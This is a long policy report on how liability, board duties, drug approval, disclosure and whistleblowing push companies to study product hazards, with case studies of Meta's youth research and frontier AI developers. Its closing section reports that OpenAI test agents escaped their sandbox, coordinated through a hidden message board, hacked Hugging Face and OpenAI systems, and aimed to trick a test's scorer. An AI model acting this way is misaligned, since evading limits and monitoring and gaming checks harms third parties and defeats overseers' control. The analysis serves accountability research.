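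Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to try in good faith to monitor the company's central legal and safety risks. This board oversight duty comes from the courts of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after a health-care company in a 1996 case.

Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Carelessness alone is not a breach. In principle, this rule addresses strategic ignorance directly, because directors who never arranged to be told about a hazard can't use their ignorance as a defence.

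For more than two decades, shareholders rarely got far with these claims. Then the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) sets out the shareholder's allegations. Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board minutes for those years do not mention them. The board's only discussion of sanitation in 2014 was a remark that an outside audit "went well". The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials notified the company of positive samples, and did not discuss listeria. The company issued its first recall four days after the meeting.

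A lower court had dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder was really complaining about how well they worked. The Supreme Court replied that none of those controls reached the board. The directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it, even though the company's only product was a food. The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed the allegations were true.

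Boeing's shareholders brought a similar suit over the 737 MAX. In 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed it to continue, saying that the directors had missed a "red flag" about the plane's safety, and the two sides soon settled for $237.5 million. The directors paid none of it because they were fully insured, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement*.

The settlement money, minus the lawyers' fees, went to Boeing (The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*). Shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf, for the harm its directors did to it. The victims' families received nothing from this settlement. Neither Boeing nor the directors admitted wrongdoing (AP's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes*, 2021). The crashes had cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to court documents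 cited in Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021), so the settlement equalled a little over 1% of the loss.

The settlement also changed how the board worked. Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

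In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and never put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case.

The board had received many reports about inexperienced workers, poor record-keeping and repairs to defective parts, problems that all contributed to the accident. The shareholders called these reports red flags. Zurn saw the problems as general risks of building airplanes, which managers were trying to reduce, and found no sign that directors had knowingly ignored a violation.

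A court has good reason to be this cautious, because hindsight strongly affects people's judgments of blame. But the outcome also shows how directors can satisfy the duty without making the product safe. In *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*, the law firm Cooley advised companies that a well-documented oversight process is a powerful defence.

Shareholders still usually lose. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2022), in *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw*, counted 21 rulings on whether such claims could proceed. Claims survived in four of the nine rulings from the first 14 months after the Blue Bell decision, but in only one of the twelve from the next two years. Lawyers at their firm later defended Boeing's directors, though anyone can check the count. With so few cases, the fall could be due to chance. If the odds of success had never changed,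 at least four of the five successes would still have been in the first group about 8% of the time. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware case of this kind and concluded that the duty has reshaped what boards do but rarely makes directors liable.

Another gap, which matters more for new hazards, is that the duty mostly reinforces existing rules, and dangerous products often go on sale before any rules cover them. All five successful claims involved some breach of a law or regulation, and Stuhlmiller and Mammarella found that claims about ordinary business risks usually fail. Selling leaded petrol was legal for decades, so Ethyl's directors would probably have been safe from such a suit.

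### Approval before sale

A company that must prove its product is safe before selling it loses money by staying ignorant of its risks. The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey objected repeatedly because she found the safety data inadequate. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal linking the drug to nerve damage, and she asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy.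 Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times to press for approval. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, and Merrell gave up its application the following March.

Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects, because the law required Merrell to show that the drug was safe and the company had not done so. Her refusal did not protect everyone, because Merrell had already given doctors more than 2 million tablets for what it called clinical trials. At least 17 American babies were born with defects linked to the drug.

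In 1962 Congress responded with amendments that required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Thalidomide was an argument for the safety rules Kelsey already had and for ending the 60-day deadline, but most critics object to the new effectiveness requirement.

Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 drug amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and concluded that the lost benefits of those drugs far outweighed the savings from keeping useless ones off the market.

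Some of the fall had other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Many of the earlier drugs also had little value. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 ineffective.

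Better evidence on delay comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Under worst-case assumptions about every drug approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, they estimated a loss of at most 56,000 years. So the critics are right that slow approval can kill people. But these gains came from doing the same review faster, so they support paying for more reviewers and don't weaken the case for review itself.

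Approval fails when the approver depends on the company for its information. The FDA approved OxyContin's misleading label without clinical studies of abuse. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, had delegated much of that work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. In its 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and the agency left the software out of its training requirements. (Prosecutors charged one of the pilots individually, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.)

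### Publicity and compulsory disclosure

From 2009, the US workplace safety regulator OSHA sent local newspapers and trade journals a press release whenever an inspection led to a large fine. The threshold was $40,000 in most regions. OSHA wanted to scare other employers as well as shame the one it had fined.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) used the threshold to test whether the press releases worked. A workplace with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Johnson compared what happened after each kind of case at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. This method, called regression discontinuity, works only if employers can't control which side of the threshold they fall on. OSHA had told its staff about the threshold but not the public, so employers could not aim for a fine just below it.

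After a press release, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. By comparison, earlier research found that inspecting a site reduced later violations there by 28 to 48%. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also became less common, which suggests that employers improved safety and not only their paperwork. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that smaller effects reached workplaces up to 50 kilometres away. OSHA's former director said that company lawyers had told him their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

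The study's most famous figure is less certain. The published version, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), equates one press release with 210 inspections, but the figure in the 2017 draft was "at least 40". By either figure, press releases achieve a lot for little effort, since OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year.

In the 2017 draft, employers improved only in areas where unions were strong, including employers without a union of their own. Shame therefore seems to have had little to do with the improvement. Workers apparently need enough bargaining power to penalize an employer for a bad reputation. The American Economic Association points out that the decline of unions and local newspapers may therefore weaken the policy.

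Routine disclosure can work too. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), whom Johnson cites, studied a rule that made water suppliers report their water quality to customers every year. In Massachusetts, the larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their violations by 30 to 44%.

Both policies publicised breaches of standards that already existed. A disclosure law can miss a hazard that only the company knows about. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much they release of each chemical on a federal list, the Toxics Release Inventory. PFOA was not on the list until 2020, decades after DuPont had found it in its neighbours' tap water.

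### Whistleblowing

Employees are often the first to know about a hazard. If they can report it safely, a company that hides it is more likely to get caught, and managers have to worry that anyone who attended a meeting about it might report it.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. The employees' share was 41% in health care and 14% in other industries. The researchers think financial rewards explain much of the difference. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of what it recovers, and the government pays for a lot of health care.

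Health care could differ in other ways, but a later reward programme gives similar results. In 2010 Congress created rewards for reporting securities fraud. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed under state laws. They estimate that the programme made accounting fraud 12 to 22% less likely.

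Whistleblower complaints also seem to help when there is no reward for making them. Wilde (2017) studied companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. For at least two years afterward, these companies were less likely than similar ones to misreport their accounts. Some of this improvement may just be a return to normal, because employees are most likely to complain when a company's misconduct is at its worst.

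In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who blew the whistle, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Fear of such retaliation keeps other people quiet. In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees filed more safety complaints when some states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less frightening.

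Fear of retaliation can last for years, as it did at General Motors. Courtland Kelley, who worked on vehicle quality, sued the company in 2003, claiming that it had punished him for raising safety problems, and lost the case. Years later, after the ignition-switch recall, Kelley's successor told GM's investigators that he had been reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed Kelley had lost the job for doing so.

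Internal hotlines are no substitute for legal protection unless employees trust them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing set up a confidential reporting system called Speak Up. In December 2023, its directors learned that employees had filed fewer reports than the year before. That could mean that the factories had fewer problems or that workers trusted the system less. A month later, a door plug blew off a 737 MAX. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies too.

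Nearly all the best evidence concerns financial fraud. An accountant can usually recognise a false invoice, but an engineer who worries about a product may be mistaken in good faith. Rewards based on recovered money also give people little incentive to report a hazard before it has hurt anyone.

### Tylenol and CFCs

In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. Within roughly a week, the maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million. It brought the drug back in tamper-resistant packaging within months and regained most of its customers within a year.

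The company responded admirably, but it had unusually strong reasons to do so. The victims died within hours and the newspapers named the product, so the company had nothing left to conceal. The poisoner was an outsider, so the company could recall the product without admitting fault. It could also keep selling the same drug in a safer package. Even so, it kept selling capsules until 1986, when another customer died of cyanide poisoning and it switched to solid tablets.

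Tylenol also posed a less visible danger. Its active ingredient, acetaminophen (also called paracetamol), can destroy the liver at doses not far above the recommended maximum. ProPublica's *Use Only as Directed* (2013) reported that about 150 Americans a year died from accidental overdoses, and that the company had repeatedly resisted stronger safety measures. The company maintained that the drug was safe when people followed the directions. These deaths happened one at a time, often to people who had taken several medicines, and never led to a recall like the one in 1982.

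DuPont's exit from CFCs is harder to explain, because the harm was invisible and slow. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory but promised in advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

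Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925. But this time the industry did not control the research. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and American government agencies studied its cause. DuPont supported international limits in 1986, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

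DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a worldwide limit on CFCs. They brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was developing substitutes that it could sell at higher prices. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont supported the limit partly because it expected to profit from the switch. A global treaty also meant that no rival could take over its customers, which removed the "someone else would do it" excuse.

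DuPont made its decisions about PFOA and CFCs within four years of each other, so a difference in corporate character is unlikely to explain why it acted on one and not the other. In 1984, only DuPont knew about the PFOA in the tap water, no regulator was threatening to limit it, and giving it up would have been expensive. By 1988, anyone could read about the ozone hole, a treaty was coming, and DuPont had something else to sell. We can't tell from these two successes which condition mattered most, since several were present in both. They do suggest that a company is much more likely to act once outsiders can see the harm and the company has another way to make money.

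Of these safeguards, only approval routinely makes companies do studies they would rather avoid. Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that might make AI companies do such studies, including compulsory experiments, changes to liability, and limits on confidentiality. The table shows what each older safeguard needs in order to work.

| Safeguard | Someone outside who knows | A harm that can be traced | A firm able to pay | Time to act |
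|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and fines | Needed to start a case; discovery can then reveal more | Essential for damages; a fine may need only a violation | Essential | Payment often comes years after the harm |
| Board oversight duty | Not needed if directors get honest reports; shareholders need the records to sue | Usually needs a broken law as well | Matters little, since insurers usually pay | Directors need a warning before the harm |
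| Approval before sale | A regulator with reliable data | Not needed; missing evidence is enough | Only enough to pay for the tests | Built in, at the cost of delaying good products |
| Publicity and disclosure | An inspector, or an honest report from the firm | Not needed if a known standard exists | Not needed, but workers or customers must be able to react | Can work before anyone is hurt |
| Whistleblowing | An insider who speaks and an outsider who listens | Not needed, but clear evidence helps | Needed only where rewards come from penalties | Depends on how soon the insider speaks |

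## Trial evidence: Meta's research on young users

Whistleblowers, private lawyers and state governments have recently used several of these safeguards against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The case is a close precedent for AI developers because Meta is a software company that now also trains frontier AI models, and juries have seen its research on young users. Like an AI developer, Meta can change its product for millions of people and measure the effects, and outsiders rarely see the results unless the company shares them.

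Meta denies the allegations. It settled with most American states before their trial reached a verdict, so much of the evidence below comes from documents that Meta's opponents selected and no court has ruled on.

### What the company studied

In April 2019 the Meta executive David Ginsberg asked Mark Zuckerberg for 24 engineers, researchers and other staff to study and reduce loneliness and compulsive use on Instagram and Facebook. A week later Susan Li, now the chief financial officer, told Ginsberg that the project was "not funded", according to The New York Times' *How Mark Zuckerberg's Meta Failed Children on Safety*. A rejected proposal can be evidence of strategic ignorance. But companies routinely turn down proposals, so the email would be stronger evidence if it showed that managers feared what the research might find.

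Other Meta research became public in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published leaked slides. According to one from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that among girls struggling with any of 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Neither figure shows what Instagram caused, because the surveys recorded girls' own opinions of its effects.

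In January 2020 Meta also ran an experiment, Project Daisy, that hid the number of likes on posts. Earlier research had suggested that teenagers who got fewer likes, particularly girls, sometimes had worse mental health. Platformer reports that Meta has long called the results inconclusive. The states alleged that Meta estimated hiding likes would cost it 1% of its advertising revenue, and then declined to make it the default. Based on Meta's 2020 advertising revenue of about $84 billion, that would be roughly $840 million a year. If the allegation is right, Meta had a strong financial reason to find the results inconclusive, though they may have been inconclusive anyway.

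### Project Mercury

The most disputed study is Project Mercury, which began in 2019. Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that its aims included measuring how the company's apps affected political polarisation and well-being. Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of giving up Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

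American school districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work and kept the findings to itself. Internally, the company blamed the results on the existing "media narrative" about Facebook. According to Firstpost, one employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another asked whether Meta would look like the cigarette makers who had hidden evidence of harm. The districts also allege that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew", as quoted by Legal Reader.

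Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed (HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*). Its objection about the media has some merit. Participants know they have quit Facebook, so those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. The finding also concerned Facebook users in general, which makes it weaker evidence about teenagers on Instagram. Whether Meta misled Congress therefore depends partly on what Congress asked.

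A company that took the objection seriously could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, or run a longer study. The objection was convenient for Meta, as the naproxen theory was for Merck. But Merck kept collecting heart data, while the school districts say Meta stopped investigating.

### What former employees said

At the states' trial in August 2026, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that internal studies had shown much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than Meta acknowledged publicly (Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026)). In a 2021 survey that Béjar has described to Congress, about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

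Meta has replied that such surveys and its public figures measure different things. The public figures estimate how often people see posts that break its rules, and a message can upset a teenager without breaking any rule. Both could therefore be accurate. But a parent would have learned much more about how often children had bad experiences from the unpublished surveys.

The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a feature called Take a Break, which nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly when very few teenagers used it. Mosseri defended Meta's record on child safety and privacy.

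### What independent researchers have found

Outside scientists still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. This is a correlation, and it may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

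Experiments give better evidence of cause, and they have also found small effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. That difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect of leaving Instagram was smaller overall and seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

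A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. If social media made one teenager in 20 worse off by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be only 0.05 standard deviations. These experiments also remove one person from a platform while that person's friends stay on it, so they can't measure what happens when a whole school joins. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) came closer in *Social Media and Mental Health*, which used the different dates on which Facebook reached American colleges. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Facebook was then a much simpler product, and the students were older than most of the children in these lawsuits.

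In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The same year, the Surgeon General warned that there was not enough evidence to call social media safe for adolescents. These statements are compatible, because the committee asked whether harm had been proven and the Surgeon General asked whether safety had. The two sides in the 1925 debate over leaded petrol differed in the same way.

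The states did not have to settle this argument to show deception. They could compare what Meta knew with what it told parents.

### The verdicts

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. That case was mainly about sexual predators. According to the state's trial lawyers, Motley Rice, the state alleged that Meta had failed to protect children from them and had misrepresented the risks. In August the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm, and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. These dates and sums come from PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

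The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The verdict concerned one person's experience and doesn't establish how the platforms affect teenagers in general.

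In October 2026, Meta faced an even larger award of $25 billion in a New Mexico privacy case, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026). The case is separate from the research on young users.

### The settlement with the states

The states' own case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss their claims, because the two sides disputed facts about deception and harmful design that only a trial could resolve (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). She planned to use an eight-member jury whose verdict would only advise her (Atkins, *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL*, 2026).

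In the second week, before Zuckerberg testified, Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Gonzalez Rogers approved it on 26 August, hours after the parties filed it, and it took effect the next day.

The company must make these changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, not counting messages or videos of at least 22 minutes;
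- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.;
- hidden like counts by default, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised;
- stricter age checks.

Parents can lift the time limit and the night block. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion over about ten years and up to $17.1 billion in total (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026). Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. The full $17 billion is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). At the 7% discount rate used earlier, the guaranteed payments were worth about $9.6 billion when the judge approved them. Meta expected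 to record a charge of about $10 billion.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called the sum "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow." Florida refused to join the settlement, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts," Orlando Weekly reports. The four states at the trial had sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). If Meta thought it had even a 10% chance of owing that much, its expected cost was $20 billion, so settling with nearly every state for less was a good deal.

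Meta pays the last $5 billion or so only if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and the larger of those companies also face comparable payments. Meta has nevertheless urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the limits, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another" (Meta). DuPont had a similar reason to prefer a worldwide limit on CFCs.

The settlement does not end claims by individuals and school districts. In October Meta settled with a teenager during another trial over claims about depression and eating disorders (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)).

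### Does exposure discourage research?

Meta's opponents used its own research against it. A rival that had never surveyed teenagers would have had no slides to leak and no study for the school districts to quote. Other companies could conclude that they are safer not doing such research, as the theory of liability and testing predicts.

The dates of Meta's decisions complicate this argument. The company declined to fund Ginsberg's project in 2019, and the school districts say it ended Project Mercury after the 2020 results. Both decisions came before the 2021 leak and the states' 2023 lawsuit, so Meta can't have been reacting to either, though it may already have feared lawsuits. If the allegations are true, a company can avoid research on its product's harms before anyone has punished it for such research.

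There is better evidence that the leak changed how Meta handled research. In September 2025 the former Meta researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Whistleblowers said that after the 2021 leak, company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked such work. Meta called this a false narrative built from selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That figure suggests research continued, but it doesn't show whether lawyers kept researchers away from the most damaging questions.

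A month later, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold certain messages about research on teenagers. She found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings to reduce liability. Meta described the messages as routine legal advice and said that nobody had deleted any findings. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers also raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege when she approved the settlement. Exposure may therefore have led Meta to involve lawyers in some research, making it harder for outsiders to obtain, even if the amount of research stayed the same.

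It is too early to know what other companies learned from the 2026 verdicts. The effect probably depends on what courts punish. A company that publishes an unwelcome result can still be sued for negligence, but it is much harder to accuse of hiding the result. The 2020 election experiments show that such results can be published. Meta helped run the experiments, which found that people felt slightly better without its products, and agreed to let the academics control what the papers said.

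Courts can also require a company to measure the effects of its products. Under the settlement, Meta must give the auditor data on how well its pauses for teenagers work, and the auditor must publish summaries. Meta has separately promised to set up an independent foundation that would give researchers data from users who consent. Those data would do more to answer the scientific question, but PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed agreement, so the states can't use the agreement to make Meta create it.

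## Testimony and lawsuits: frontier AI developers

The record on frontier AI models is much shorter than the one on Meta, whose research reached outsiders through leaks and then lawsuits. It consists mainly of former employees' accounts, two lawsuits from November 2026, and OpenAI's reports on a serious loss-of-control incident in July 2026, in which AI systems acted outside the limits their developer had set without anyone directing them to. Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling or a formal answer by early December.

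This evidence varies a lot in strength. An allegation is one side's claim. An admission is something the company concedes, and it is most reliable when it hurts the company. A document is a record someone made at the time. A finding comes from a court or an independent investigator who has seen the evidence.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

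OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the equity clause existed, but said that the company had never used it and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading them, so his signature doesn't prove that he was lying. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former employees from the promise.

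An admission and a document both confirm that the clause existed. It gave OpenAI a way to keep former employees quiet, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had any particular danger to hide. Because the promise was itself secret, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no concerns or because they had signed. The silent managers in Dye's model create the same uncertainty.

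In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting problems to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports.

### Withheld research, a dismissal and a resignation

In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research suggesting that AI could harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left that September after telling colleagues that his team was struggling to do rigorous analysis while acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI denied the charge and said it had widened its economic research since hiring a chief economist in 2024.

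Cunningham's message documents only what one economist thought, so the wider claim is still an allegation. If it is true, OpenAI was hiding evidence, though in a mild form. Outside economists can study jobs without OpenAI's help, but they lack its records of how people use ChatGPT. A dated list of every study the team started would help settle the question, as a public list of trials would for a drug company. Similar lists would help test later claims that AI companies shelved other studies.

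A former xAI engineer sued in June 2026 over his dismissal. His account is also an allegation, and a verdict would mainly establish why xAI fired him. Courtland Kelley lost a similar case against General Motors, although the company's ignition switches were dangerous.

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic. People who give up well-paid jobs over a risk usually believe their own warnings, so those warnings deserve more weight than anonymous complaints. But a resignation doesn't by itself show that a company hid a risk, because employees can also resign when they disagree with their managers about a danger that everyone at the company knows about.

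### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.) OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents rarely gave up on those 198 tasks, and some started looking for help outside the test.

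This timeline combines OpenAI's post with details of its technical report from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | An internal team saw both |
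| 27 June | Used an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided the test need not stop |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Opened a security investigation, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
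| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | Asked Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an internal alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Linked its agents to the attack and announced it |

According to OpenAI's dates, the main break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, which fits California's estimate that the attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

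Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation in August. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The investigators based these findings on the agents' messages and written reasoning, but OpenAI supplied the data and asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the weeks in which OpenAI staff missed the early warnings, so we depend on OpenAI's own account of those weeks.

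METR and Redwood also corrected OpenAI about the agents' motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's first statement (2026) had said they were after the test's answers, but they already knew how to produce those. OpenAI later added that its own version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to beat, so the attack gained them nothing. The first statement looks like an honest mistake, since OpenAI had called its findings preliminary and published a fuller explanation five weeks later.

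### How OpenAI found out

California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI's published statements conflict with that. In July, it said its own security team had found the activity. In August, it said an internal alert on 19 July had led staff to the connection, and that OpenAI had then notified Hugging Face.

OpenAI may have told the state something different in private, or the state's lawyers may be wrong. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, so OpenAI knew about the attack before it knew its own agents were responsible. By either account, OpenAI's agents had been inside another company's systems for days without its knowledge.

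### Ignoring, not looking or honest error?

OpenAI's most important admission is about the weeks before the attack. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should" instead of "could". "Should" would be much more damaging in a negligence case, because using it amounts to admitting that a careful company would have acted.

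The sightings in May, the alert in June and the outage in July would all be in OpenAI's records even if the agents had never attacked Hugging Face, although hindsight can make any warning look obvious. They are good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen an escape, but weaker evidence that it could have foreseen hundreds of agents working together to attack an outside company.

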